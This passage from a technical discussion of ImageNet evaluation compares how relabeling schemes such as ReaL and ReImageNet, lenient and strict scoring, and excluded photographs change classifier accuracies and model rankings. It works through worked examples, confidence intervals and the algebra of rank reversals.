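| Cluttered desk | mouse | mouse, desk, keyboard | mouse | desk |
| Mouse on its own | mouse | mouse | joystick | mouse |
| Portable computer | laptop | laptop | laptop | notebook |
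| Yellow bus | passenger car | school bus | passenger car | school bus |
| Pet ferret | black-footed ferret | none | black-footed ferret | polecat |

The predictions and the new labels stay the same throughout, and only the scoring rule changes:

| Scoring rule | Photographs counted | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 on old labels | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| ReaL accuracy | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| ReImageNet accuracy | 4 | 50% | 100% |
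| Per-class average | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| New labels, equivalents or the old label | 5 | 80% | 80% |

Model 1 is far ahead on the old labels but behind under ReaL's formula. It falls further behind under ReImageNet's formula, because that formula counts "notebook" as "laptop".

The per-class average puts Model 1 back in front. It drops the bus and the ferret because their old labels are wrong, so Model 2 gets no credit for recognizing the bus. Each model is then right on two of the three remaining photographs. But Model 1's mistake is in a class with two photographs, and Model 2's is in a class with one, so Model 2's costs twice as much. (Shankar and colleagues accepted synonyms when they reviewed predictions. If "notebook" were in the set, Model 2 would score 100% here too.)

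Near-synonyms affect the old scores too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats equivalent classes as interchangeable under both the old and the new labels. Model 2 would then score 40% on the old labels instead of 20%. If only the new labels are scored this way, some of the apparent benefit of relabeling comes from merging class names.

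### Lenient and strict scoring

The last row of the table is an example of lenient scoring, which accepts both the old label and the new ones. Strict scoring accepts only the new labels. Under lenient scoring, Model 1 gets credit for calling a school bus a railway carriage.

Lenient scoring cannot lower any model's score, because the photographs are the same and every answer that matched the old label still counts. The new labels can only turn wrong answers into right ones. This would be true even if the new labels were nonsense, so a higher score under lenient scoring is no evidence that they are good.

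Guo measured how much the choice of scoring matters on ImageNet-Hard, a test set whose makers kept pictures that the image-text model CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, and ReImageNet has a firm annotation for 5,464 of them. On those 5,464, the best of 103 models scored 62.5% with the original answers and 70.5% with lenient scoring.

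Strict scoring needs photographs with at least one valid class, which left 4,767. On these, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain of only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2). Of the predictions previously marked wrong, 26% now counted as correct. Of those previously marked correct, 13% now counted as wrong because the model had named a class that ReImageNet's annotators did not find in the picture.

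Those percentages come to roughly 440 answers gained and 400 lost. The lenient gain of 8.0 points on 5,464 photographs is also about 440 answers. So both methods credit about the same number of answers that were wrongly rejected under the original scoring, but only strict scoring subtracts the ones that were wrongly accepted.

Strict scoring can still be wrong, because it assumes the new labels are complete. Some of the 400 lost answers may name a less noticeable object that ReImageNet's annotators were free to leave out, and lenient scoring protects a model against such omissions. Guo reports results under both methods, and the models rank in nearly the same order either way. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.95 between the original and lenient rankings and 0.93 between the original and strict rankings.

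An earlier version of Guo's analysis mistakenly compared strict accuracy on the 4,767 photographs with original accuracy on all 5,464, which gave a gain of 2.7 points. About 1.7 of those points came from dropping the 697 photographs without a valid class, on which the model had scored only 50.8%.

### Photographs with no valid class

The photograph of the pet ferret has no correct label among the 1,000 classes. The formulas for ReaL and ReImageNet exclude such photographs. Lenient scoring keeps them and counts the old label as correct, even though it matches nothing in the picture. Keeping them and counting every answer as wrong would lower all scores and make 100% impossible.

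The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, which came out a few months before ReImageNet and shares several of its authors, instead counted every answer to these photographs as correct. If a share q of the photographs has no valid class and a model's accuracy on the rest is a, its score under this rule is

q + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − a).

The bonus q(1 − a) is largest for the weakest models. In that study, which covered 625 classes, no answer could be wrong on 4.3% of the photographs (q). Leaving these photographs out would lower the score of the weakest model, PaliGemma 2, from 47.9% to 45.6%, but that of the strongest, EVA-02, only from 90.0% to 89.6%. PaliGemma 2 also had the study's largest reported gain from relabeling, 10.8 points, of which up to 4.3 could come from these photographs.

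Leaving out the photographs in which annotators found no ImageNet class also changes the scores on the old labels. Volkov and colleagues report that EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, matches the old label on 90.7% of all 50,000 photographs and 91.3% of the 48,114 with a valid class. GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, matches it on 71.3% and 72.5%. It follows that EVA-02 reproduced the old label for about 75% of the excluded photographs, and GPT-5.4 for about 40%.

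Excluding the photographs therefore removes more correct old-label predictions from EVA-02 than from GPT-5.4. Because of the exclusion, GPT-5.4's 77.6% on the new labels should be compared with 72.5%, its old-label accuracy without those photographs, rather than 71.3%, its old-label accuracy with them. Of the 6.3-point difference between 71.3% and 77.6%, relabeling accounts for 5.1 points and the exclusion for 1.2.

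The rule for the Shankar labels excludes many more photographs. Applying it to ImageNet's validation set, using ReImageNet's judgments, would remove at least the 6,036 whose old labels are wrong.

### Easier for everyone, including a guesser

Adding correct answers makes a test easier even for someone who guesses. A guesser who picks one of the 1,000 classes at random has a 0.1% chance of matching a single label. ReaL has an average of 1.23 labels per photograph, which raises the chance to 0.123%. This is still negligible, but it is 23% higher even though the guesser has not improved.

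The effect is much larger for someone who can see the objects but doesn't know which one ImageNet's makers recorded. Beyer and colleagues consider an imaginary model that picks one of the accepted ReaL labels at random, so it scores 100% under ReaL. On the old labels, it would be right for only 29.9% of photographs in the class "desktop computer", because most of these also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk.

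Real models fall between these extremes. Shankar and colleagues found that accepting any label their reviewers had approved raised accuracy above top-1 by a median of 8.9 points across 72 models. Some of this gain is a fair correction, and some may come from models that failed to recognize the main object but happened to name another one.

An older remedy was top-5 accuracy, which gives a model five guesses at a single label. It helps with cluttered scenes but also makes unambiguous images too easy to get right. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that recognizes a turtle can guess all five and always be scored correct. Accuracy with several accepted labels was a median of 7.4 points below top-5 accuracy in the same comparison. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that top-5 accuracy inflates scores on photographs with one object.

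Volkov and colleagues found little sign that models do better on photographs with more valid labels, even though each extra label gives a model another way to be correct. EVA-02 scored 91.5% on photographs with one valid class and 92.3% on those with six or more. DINOv3, which learned from unlabeled images and then classified photographs by comparing them with labeled ones, fell from 89.0% to 84.4% between the same two groups. They suggest that scenes with many labels are also harder, because they contain many small objects, and that this cancels out the advantage of having more correct answers.

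A stricter scoring rule can require more than one right answer per photograph. Beyer and colleagues also checked models' second and third answers, which were much less accurate than the first. But models with better first answers also had better second and third ones, so the team kept the simpler measure. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* (2024) proposes evaluating a model's top k answers, where k is the number of valid labels for the photograph.

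### Cropping back to one object

Another way to avoid multiple right answers is to change the input. Volkov and colleagues used ReImageNet's boxes to cut out the labeled objects, then asked models to classify them one at a time. This gave 96,051 tight crops, which cover 33% of the original photograph on average. They scored the crops in three ways:

- "Largest" uses only the crop from the biggest box in each photograph.
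- "Any" counts a photograph as correct if the model gets at least one of its crops right.
- "All" treats every crop as a separate test image.

Tight crops remove the surroundings, which models often need. Volkov and colleagues therefore also made expanded crops by stretching each box in all four directions until it would touch another box. They left out boxes that already overlapped. Each of the 38,628 expanded crops contains exactly one annotated object, and the average crop covers 82% of its photograph.

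| Model | Whole photograph | Largest | Any | All | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 69.8% | 81.7% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP2-g (matches images to text) | 89.0% | 82.2% | 93.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | 89.8% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 58.0% | 77.8% |

EVA-02 is 2.4 points ahead of SigLIP2-g on whole photographs but behind it on all four crop measures, by 13.5 points on all tight crops and 1.1 points on expanded ones. Accuracy under "Any" is about 10 points higher than under "Largest" for most models, so they often miss the biggest object but recognize a smaller one. Like top-5 accuracy, "Any" is generous because a model gets several chances, such as six for a photograph with six crops.

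These scores don't isolate the effect of the labels, because cropping changes the images too. Volkov and colleagues attribute EVA-02's large drop on tight crops to its training on full images, which did not prepare it for small objects cut out of their scenes. Expanded crops are closer to ordinary photographs, but they cover only 40% of the boxes. They leave out objects that touch or overlap, such as a groom and his bow tie, which are some of the cases that made multiple labels necessary. A crop with one annotated object can also contain objects the annotators didn't label.

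A simpler alternative is to keep whole photographs but use only the 31,448 that have exactly one valid class. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on these and SigLIP2-g 89.7%, so EVA-02 leads again, as it does on the full set. This test avoids both cropping and multiple answers, but it doesn't measure accuracy on cluttered scenes.

### What to report

A report should give accuracy under both the old and new labels, computed on the same photographs, because readers can't interpret the new figure without the old one. It should also give the scoring formula, including how it treats equivalent classes, classes that contain others, and unclear labels. If photographs are excluded, the report should state how many and why, and give the old-label accuracy before and after the exclusion. If the new labels reject some old ones, both lenient and strict scores are useful. Shankar and colleagues also recommend separate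 scores for dogs, other animals and objects, because labels for objects are more reliable.

The uncertainty of a difference between two scores depends on the photographs where they disagree. Suppose that b photographs are right only under the first scoring and c only under the second, out of n. The difference is (b − c)/n, and an approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

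With about 440 answers gained and 400 lost on 4,767 photographs, this gives a margin of 1.2 points, which matches the interval Guo reports for strict scoring. Guo got that interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing photographs at random with replacement and recomputing the scores each time. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of photographs would give a margin of 1.9 points.

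The same method works for two models scored on the same photographs. Shankar and colleagues compared their best model with their best human labeler on 1,000 validation photographs. The model's accuracy was 95.5% (interval 94.0% to 96.7%), and the human's was 97.3% (interval 96.0% to 98.2%). McNemar's test, which uses only the photographs that one got right and the other got wrong, gave a p-value of 0.037 for the difference, even though the intervals overlap.

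These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of photographs and treat the labels as fixed, so they do not show whether a difference of a point or two would remain if annotators relabeled the photographs again.

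## Plotting accuracy on the new labels against accuracy on the old

Relabeling raises most models' scores, so a gain of five points for one model means little without other models to compare it with. A plot of many models shows which gains are typical. For changed labels, the procedure is:

1. Choose models that differ in accuracy, design and training data, including some that did not learn from the old labels.
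2. Run each model once on the old photographs, save its top answers, and score those same answers under both sets of labels.
3. Plot old accuracy on the horizontal axis and new accuracy on the vertical axis, using the probit scale for both, and fit a line.
4. Add intervals. Miller and colleagues used 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. At 90% accuracy on 50,000 photographs, the interval is about 0.26 points either way.
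5. Look for models that lie off the line by more than their intervals, and check what they have in common.

The intervals in step 4 treat each model on its own. A comparison of two models needs the paired interval instead.

### The ReaL table

Beyer and colleagues published both accuracies for 29 models and an ensemble of the three best. The table shows about half of them, and its last column marks models whose predictions supplied candidate labels for ReaL's raters.

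| Model | Old labels | ReaL | Gain | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% | 6.52 | |
| VGG-16 | 71.56% | 79.01% | 7.45 | yes |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% | 6.84 | |
| SimCLR | 76.56% | 82.82% | 6.26 | |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24% | 84.79% | 6.55 | |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | 79.18% | 85.18% | 6.00 | |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d IG | 82.65% | 88.19% | 5.54 | yes |
| Assemble ResNet-50 | 82.76% | 87.82% | 5.06 | |
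| Assemble ResNet-152 | 84.19% | 88.65% | 4.46 | |
| BiT-M | 85.40% | 89.02% | 3.62 | yes |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d IG | 85.40% | 89.11% | 3.71 | |
| Fix-ResNeXt-101 32x48d IG | 86.36% | 89.73% | 3.37 | |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% | 2.99 | yes |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.38% | 90.55% | 2.17 | |
| Ensemble of three | 89.03% | 91.20% | 2.17 | |
| The old labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% | −9.98 | |

The old accuracy column appears to use the standard figures for all 50,000 photographs, while the ReaL column leaves out photographs without a ReaL label, which is also the instruction on TensorFlow's page for the dataset. This difference probably affects some models a little more than others.

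Beyer and colleagues ordered the models by old accuracy, split them in half and fitted a line to each half, in plain percentages. The slope was 0.86 for the weaker half and 0.51 for the stronger half, so among the stronger models an extra point on the old labels came with only about half a point on ReaL. A Z-test of the difference between the slopes gave p < 0.001.

The published slopes seem to rest on fewer models than the published table. Refitting all 29 single models gives about 0.97 and 0.58. Without the three weakest, which are far from the rest, the slopes are 0.85 and 0.56, with standard errors of about 0.025 and 0.029. The test statistic is then

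z = (0.847 − 0.560) / √(0.025² + 0.029²) ≈ 7.4,

so the bend is still far too large to put down to scatter around the two lines. However, the test treats the models as independent, and many are variants of one another.

The two halves differ in more than accuracy, because the stronger half contains all the models that learned from outside photographs. "IG" in the table marks models first trained on Instagram photographs. For ResNeXt-101 32x8d, this training added 3.5 points on the old labels and 3.0 on ReaL. Moving to the much larger 32x48d version added another 2.8 points on the old labels but only 0.9 on ReaL. Two comparisons prove little, but they suggest that the slope depends on how a model gained its accuracy as well as on how accurate it already was.

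Peychev and colleagues found a related pattern in 962 models, using different multi-label annotations. As models improve, the number of predictions that are wrong under the old labels but correct under the new annotations first rises and then falls. In the ReaL table, accuracy is higher on the new labels than on the old by 6.5 points for AlexNet, more than 7 for every model scoring between 61% and 74% on the old labels, and 2.2 for NoisyStudent-L2.

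### Why the old labels score 90.02%

The last row of the table treats the old labels as a classifier's answers. This classifier scores 100% on the old labels by definition. On ReaL, it scores 90.02%, because the old label is not among the accepted ones for about 4,700 of the 46,837 photographs.

This fixes one end of the plot, because any model that matched every old label would score 100% on the old labels and 90.02% on ReaL. NoisyStudent-L2, BiT-L and the ensemble already score above 90.02% on ReaL, and Fix-ResNeXt-101 scores just below. If NoisyStudent-L2 improved on the old labels until it matched them all, its ReaL accuracy would have to fall by half a point, so no straight line with a positive slope can pass through both its current position and that endpoint.

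Beyer and colleagues then ran what they describe as a confirmation. They took the photographs where a model disagreed with the old label and exactly one of the two answers was correct under ReaL, and counted how often it was the model's. Early models were right on fewer than half of these photographs, and the best recent ones on more than half. This result follows from the accuracies. If only the model's answer is correct on b photographs and only the old label is correct on c, the model's ReaL accuracy exceeds the old labels' 90.02% by (b − c)/46,837. A model is therefore right on more than half of these photographs exactly when its ReaL accuracy is above 90.02%, so the count does not independently confirm the accuracy comparison.

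### Is the bend only a ceiling?

The ceiling at 100% tends to flatten a plot in percentages even if nothing is wrong with the labels, and the probit scale removes this effect. If the ceiling explains the bend, the slopes should become equal after the accuracies are converted to probits. Each slope below is measured from the model in the row above.

| Model | Old accuracy, probit | ReaL accuracy, probit | Slope in percentages | Slope in probits |
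|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.160 | 0.329 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.570 | 0.807 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.780 | 1.028 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Assemble ResNet-152 | 1.002 | 1.208 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 1.194 | 1.314 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The probit slope from ResNet-152 to Assemble ResNet-152, for example, is (1.208 − 1.028) / (1.002 − 0.780) = 0.81. The probit slopes are all somewhat higher than the percentage slopes, but they still fall by about half between the first segment and the last.

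Five models are a small sample. Repeating the regression on the probit scale with the 26 models used above gives slopes of 1.02 for the weaker half and 0.69 for the stronger half. The slope drops by about a third, as it does when accuracy is plotted in percentages.

Another way to measure the bend is to extend the line fitted to the weaker half of the models out to NoisyStudent-L2. A line fitted to percentages predicts a ReaL accuracy of 93.2%, 2.6 points too high. A line fitted on the probit scale predicts 92.5%, still 1.9 points too high. By this measure, the ceiling at 100% accounts for about a quarter of the bend.

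The ceiling on ReaL accuracy could be lower than 100%, though, because some ReaL labels may be wrong in ways that no model can predict. Suppose the ceiling is 93%. Dividing the ReaL accuracies by 0.93 before converting them gives slopes of 1.50, 1.47 and 1.36 for the last three segments, so the line is nearly straight there. The old labels presumably have a ceiling too, and allowing for it would restore some of the bend. The accuracies alone do not show where either ceiling lies, so the slopes are weak evidence about why the line bends.

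However, a ceiling can only bring the models' accuracies closer together. It cannot put the worse of two models ahead except by chance, so comparing pairs of models is more informative.

### Four close contests

NoisyStudent-L2, which was trained partly on another model's labels, leads BiT-L by 0.83 points (about 415 photographs) on the old labels but by only 0.01 points (about five photographs) on ReaL. At the slope of 0.45 in this part of the plot, its lead on ReaL would have been nearly 0.4 points.

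The lead on the old labels is too large to be explained by chance in which photographs are in the test set. The two models' error rates sum to 24.1%, so exactly one of them is right on at most 24.1% of the photographs, or about 12,000. Even at that maximum, the 95% margin on the difference would be 1.96 × √12,000, or about 215 photographs, roughly half the lead.

Assemble ResNet-50, a standard network with many published improvements added, leads ResNeXt-101 32x8d IG by 0.11 points on the old labels and trails it by 0.37 points on ReaL. The lead on the old labels is only 55 photographs, which would be statistically clear only if the models differed on fewer than about 800, so they are better described as tied on those labels. The deficit on ReaL is about 173 photographs, which is statistically clear unless the models differ on more than about 7,800. That much disagreement is unlikely, since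 earlier work cited by Peychev and colleagues found that a stronger model's mistakes were typically a subset of a weaker model's.

But ResNeXt-101 32x8d IG is one of the six models that proposed ReaL's candidate labels, so its top answer was on the list for every photograph that raters saw. If Assemble ResNet-50 named a real object that was not on the list, ReaL counted the answer as wrong. With a recall of 97.1%, the lists could be missing more than a thousand labels, and 173 of those could account for the whole difference. BiT-L was also a proposer and NoisyStudent-L2 was not, so the same doubt applies to the first pair.

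SimCLR also lost its lead over ResNet-50 on the new labels, and the pair is a useful check because neither model proposed labels for the candidate lists. SimCLR, which learned its features without labels, leads by 0.46 points on the old labels and trails by 0.12 on ReaL. The ReaL difference is only about 56 photographs and could easily be chance.

ReImageNet provides a clearer reversal. Volkov and colleagues report that DINOv3 leads SigLIP2, a smaller version of SigLIP2-g, by 86.49% to 85.82% on the old labels but trails it by 87.69% to 88.43% on the new ones. These differences are about 322 and 356 photographs, and both exceed the largest possible margin. DINOv3 trails on the new labels even though Volkov and colleagues set its number of neighbors, the one adjustable part of its classifier, to the value that scored best on them. However, the new labels may favor SigLIP2, because the annotators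 saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which also matches images to text.

### Shifts, slopes, scatter and reversals

New labels can change the plot in several ways, and each supports different conclusions about the label rule.

If all models gain about the same amount on the probit scale, the line shifts but keeps its slope. Shankar and colleagues found nearly this pattern for 72 models published from 2012 to 2018, with a close linear fit and few changes in rank. A shift shows that the new test is easier or harder, but not that its labels are better.

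Sometimes only one group of models shifts. SigLIP2-g and DINOv3 are 0.25 points apart on ReImageNet's old labels and 1.3 apart on the new ones. A single line for both models would give SigLIP2-g higher effective robustness, but this cannot be robustness to new photographs, because the photographs are the same. Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. NoisyStudent-L2 is 1.9 points below the ReaL line fitted to weaker models on the probit scale, but only 0.3 below the line fitted to stronger ones.

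A flatter line means that gains on the old labels carry over less. Errors in the new labels can cause some of this flattening. If annotators assigned random classes to a share e of the photographs, every model's accuracy, and therefore the slope, would be multiplied by roughly 1 − e. Lowering the slope from 0.85 to 0.56 would take random labels on a third of the photographs. Random errors are a poor explanation for a bend, though, because they would flatten the line just as much for the weaker half of the models. A plot can also miss a bend if it lacks strong models, which may be why Shankar and colleagues, whose models reach only about 85% on the old labels, saw none.

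Scatter means that models with equal old accuracy have different new accuracy. On the relabeled ImageNet-V2, Anzaku and colleagues fitted a line to 57 strong models. Its slope was 0.58, close to the slope for the stronger half of the models on ReaL, but its R² was only 76%. Four models were visibly off the line, and the team left explaining why to later work. All the candidate labels came from a single model, EVA-02, which could have favored models that tend to make similar predictions.

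R² can also be low because the models span a narrow range of accuracy. In the stronger half of the ReaL table, a typical model is 0.3 points from the line and R² is 0.97. The same scatter over a third of the range would give an R² of 0.79. Distance from the line in points, compared with the intervals, therefore measures scatter better than R² alone.

When two models swap ranks between label sets and the gap exceeds its paired margin on both, as with DINOv3 and SigLIP2, which one scores higher depends on the choice of labels. To find out which labels are right, someone has to look at the photographs that caused the reversal.

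### Do the old labels still rank models correctly?

Peychev and colleagues argue that old-label accuracy understates how good models are but is still useful. It strongly predicts the mix of mistakes a model makes, across model designs and training sets. They focused on severe failures, meaning mistakes their software could not attribute to similar classes, objects outside ImageNet's classes, unusual examples or misleading surroundings. For man-made objects, the share of remaining mistakes that were severe fell about three times as fast once old-label accuracy passed 80%. This is roughly where the ReaL line flattens, so models were still improving there in a way ReaL accuracy does not capture.

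The old and new labels rank the models in almost the same order. Only two of the 406 pairs of single models in the ReaL table change order, and one pair is tied on the old labels. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.99. Either set of labels is enough to tell whether a model is closer to AlexNet or to BiT-L.

But the order of most of those 406 pairs was never in doubt, and a rank correlation gives them the same weight as the close ones. It also ignores the size of each lead, so it reflects neither the bend nor the disappearance of NoisyStudent-L2's 415 photographs. Apart from the tie, the table has 14 pairs of models within half a point of each other on the old labels. Both reversals are among these 14 rather than the 391 pairs that are further apart.

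Models more than half a point apart on the old labels can still change order on the new ones. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models and found that four pairs change order, with DINOv3 losing a 1.6-point lead over the original SigLIP. These pairs mix models trained in different ways, whereas most models in the ReaL table learned from ImageNet's own training labels. The old test labels are probably least reliable for comparing a model that learned from those training labels with one that did not.

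Accuracies on the old and new labels can be highly correlated even when the ranking of models is largely reversed on the disputed photographs. The accuracies that Kisel and colleagues (2026) report for 13 models give a τ of 0.87 between old and new labels. On the 1,894 photographs whose only valid class differs from the old label, the τ with the old ranking is −0.51. InternVL3.5, a multimodal language model, rises from eleventh on the old labels to first on these photographs, with 39.0% accuracy, and EVA-02 drops from first to twelfth, with 26.8%. These photographs are 6% of the set, too few to have much effect on the overall ranking. Any model that repeats old labels is also at a disadvantage on photographs chosen because those labels changed, so the results do not show that InternVL3.5 is the better classifier.

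New labels do not always settle close comparisons between models either. Tsipras and colleagues found that non-expert annotators accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the old labels. They warn that such annotators may no longer be able to tell real progress from a closer fit to ImageNet's quirks. For two models a fraction of a point apart, reporting the difference and its paired interval under each set of labels, and which models helped propose the labels, is more useful than reporting either ranking.

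## Why a model that learned the old labels better can score lower on the new ones

DINOv3 and SigLIP2 swap ranks when scored with ReImageNet's labels instead of the old ones, although their answers stay the same. The swap must come from photographs for which different answers count as correct under the old and new labels. Simple algebra gives the number of such photographs needed to reverse the ranking.

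### The arithmetic of a reversal

Suppose every photograph has exactly one old label and one new label. The *disagreement set* contains the photographs on which the two differ, and d is its share of the test set. On all other photographs the labels agree, and a model is right at a rate a. Inside the disagreement set, the model gives the old label at a rate m and the new label at a rate n. It cannot give both, so m + n is at most 1. Then

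old accuracy = (1 − d)a + dm

new accuracy = (1 − d)a + dn

and relabeling changes the model's accuracy by d(n − m). A model gains if it gives the new label more often than the old one in the disagreement set, and loses if it gives the old one more often. Its accuracy on the other photographs has no effect on the change.

A perfect copy of the old labels has a = 1, m = 1 and n = 0, so it scores 1 − d on the new ones.

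In an invented example, d is 0.12, about the share of old labels that ReImageNet's annotators rejected. Model T has learned the old labels better than Model S:

| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the labels agree (a) | 90% | 92% |
| Gives the old label where they differ (m) | 30% | 70% |
| Gives the new label where they differ (n) | 50% | 20% |
| Old accuracy | 82.8% | 89.4% |
| New accuracy | 85.2% | 83.4% |

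Model T's accuracy is 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.894 on the old labels and 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.834 on the new ones. It leads by 6.6 points on the old labels and trails by 1.8 points on the new ones, even though it recognizes more of the undisputed photographs.

In general, T leads on the old labels and S on the new ones if both of these hold:

(1 − d)(a_T − a_S) + d(m_T − m_S) > 0

(1 − d)(a_T − a_S) < d(n_S − n_T)

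The second line compares T's lead on the undisputed photographs (0.88 × 0.02, or 1.8 points) with S's lead on the disputed ones (0.12 × 0.30, or 3.6 points). If the new rule changed fewer than 6.25% of the labels and the rates stayed the same, T would still score higher overall. Changing a small share of the labels can therefore change the order of two models only if they were already close on the undisputed photographs.

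The same formulas give the slope of the accuracy line in plain percentages. Between one model and a slightly better one, it is

slope = [(1 − d)Δa + dΔn] / [(1 − d)Δa + dΔm],

where Δ means the change in each rate. While models are still learning to recognize undisputed objects, Δa is large and the slope is near 1. Once a is close to its limit, further gains on the old labels have to come from m, and when m + n is near 1, any further rise in m lowers n. The line then flattens, as it does among the stronger models on ReaL, and it turns downward if dn falls faster than (1 − d)a rises.

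Training raises m because the training labels follow the old rule, and a classifier makes the fewest training mistakes by following it too.

### When the old label is still acceptable

Let s be the share of photographs on which the new rule accepts several answers, including the old label. On these, a model gives the old label at a rate u and another accepted label at a rate v. Old accuracy counts only u, while new accuracy counts u + v, so the full effect of relabeling is

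change in accuracy = sv + d(n − m).

The photograph of a cluttered desk has the old label "mouse", but the new labels accept both "desk" and "mouse". A model that switches its answer from "desk" to "mouse" gains a point on the old labels and keeps the same score on the new ones, so relabeling no longer raises its score. Imitating the old rule on such photographs therefore flattens the line but cannot make it slope downward. These photographs can still reverse the ranking of two models, but only if the model that scores lower on the old labels gives a valid answer more often.

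On ReImageNet, the old label is one of several accepted answers for 15,279 of the 48,114 scored photographs (32%). The annotators rejected it for 4,150, so d is 8.6%, which is lower than 12% because scoring leaves out the photographs with no valid class. A model that reproduced the old labels perfectly would score 91.4% on the new ones. EVA-02 also scores 91.4%, but it gets about 1,400 of those 4,150 photographs right and about as many of the others wrong.

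### Which models repeat rejected labels

Volkov and colleagues compared ten models on the full relabeled set. The last two columns cover only the photographs whose old label the annotators rejected.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Gain | Disputed, one valid class | Disputed, several valid classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.10 | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.09 | 45.7% | 44.1% |
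| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.39 | 45.9% | 42.3% |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 2.99 | 43.7% | 37.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 2.61 | 43.0% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.25 | 42.6% | 35.3% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.20 | 35.9% | 30.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.16 | 36.7% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.70 | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 35.6% | 29.8% |

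The first three are multimodal language models, and the three SigLIP models match images to text. The last four all use ImageNet's training labels. EVA-02 and the two EfficientNets learned from them directly, and DINOv3 looks up the labels of the most similar training photographs. These four models gain the least and do worst on the disputed photographs.

GPT-5.4 beats EVA-02 on the disputed photographs with one valid class, 46.1% to 35.6%, but trails it by 13.7 points overall. The overall ranking doesn't reverse because GPT-5.4 is right on only about 435 more of those 4,150 photographs, while EVA-02 is right on about 7,000 more of the others.

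Weaker models have more wrong answers that relabeling could turn into correct ones, which could explain the larger gains at the top of the table. It doesn't explain the differences in the middle of the table, where SigLIP2-g, DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 are within 0.6 points of one another on the old labels, yet SigLIP2-g gains 2.25 points and the other two gain about 1.2 each.

The table shows n but not m. For m, there are figures in the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, who scored an earlier set of new labels on 31,250 photographs. They report how often each model matches the old label and how often it is right under both sets of labels. An answer can match the old label and be wrong under the new ones only in the disagreement set, so subtracting one figure from the other gives m. EVA-02 matches the old label on 90.13% of the photographs and is right under both sets on 84.37%. The difference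 is 1,800 photographs, out of a disagreement set of 2,972, so m is 61%. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Old accuracy | Repeats the rejected old label (m) | Gives an accepted new label (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 38% | 38% |
| SigLIP2-g | 84.1% | 48% | 34% |
| DINOv3 | 84.2% | 54% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 58% | 29% |
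| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 61% | 28% |

SigLIP2-g and DINOv3 are the most useful pair to compare because they are tied on the old labels. DINOv3, which uses ImageNet's training labels, repeats rejected labels more often than SigLIP2-g and predicts accepted ones less often.

EVA-02's accuracy barely moves in this study either (it falls by 0.1 points), because it loses 960 photographs in the disagreement set and gains about 930 elsewhere. GPT-4o has no net change in the disagreement set and gains about 1,860 photographs elsewhere. The disagreement set accounts for about half of the six-point difference between the two models' changes in accuracy. The rest comes from photographs where the old label is one of several valid answers, and from those with no valid class, for which this study counts every answer as right.

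EVA-02 seems no worse than GPT-4o at identifying what is in the disputed photographs. When it gives an answer other than the rejected label, that answer is right 72% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because EVA-02 may depart from the rejected label mainly where that label is most obviously wrong.

### Evidence that models learn the old rule

When a model repeats a label that the new annotators rejected, the label may have been right and the annotators wrong. Showing that models learn the old rule therefore requires evidence that doesn't depend on those rejections.

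Beyer and colleagues used their imaginary model that picks one of the accepted ReaL labels at random, which they call an "unbiased oracle". They considered only photographs whose old label ReaL accepts. On a photograph with k accepted labels, the oracle matches the old label with probability 1/k. If the old label were itself a random pick from the accepted ones, no model could expect to do better. They then compared real models with the oracle in 253 classes where the oracle scores below 90%, leaving out the animal classes that raters often confuse. Five of these classes are:

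| Class | Oracle | NoisyStudent | Assemble ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desktop computer | 29.9% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| muzzle | 73.8% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| convertible | 73.0% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| cucumber | 74.2% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 70.5% |
| swing | 87.5% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 72.0% |

VGG-16, an older model, scores below the oracle in three of the five classes, while the two stronger models score above it in all five. The stronger models can evidently predict from the photograph which of several correct labels ImageNet's makers recorded.

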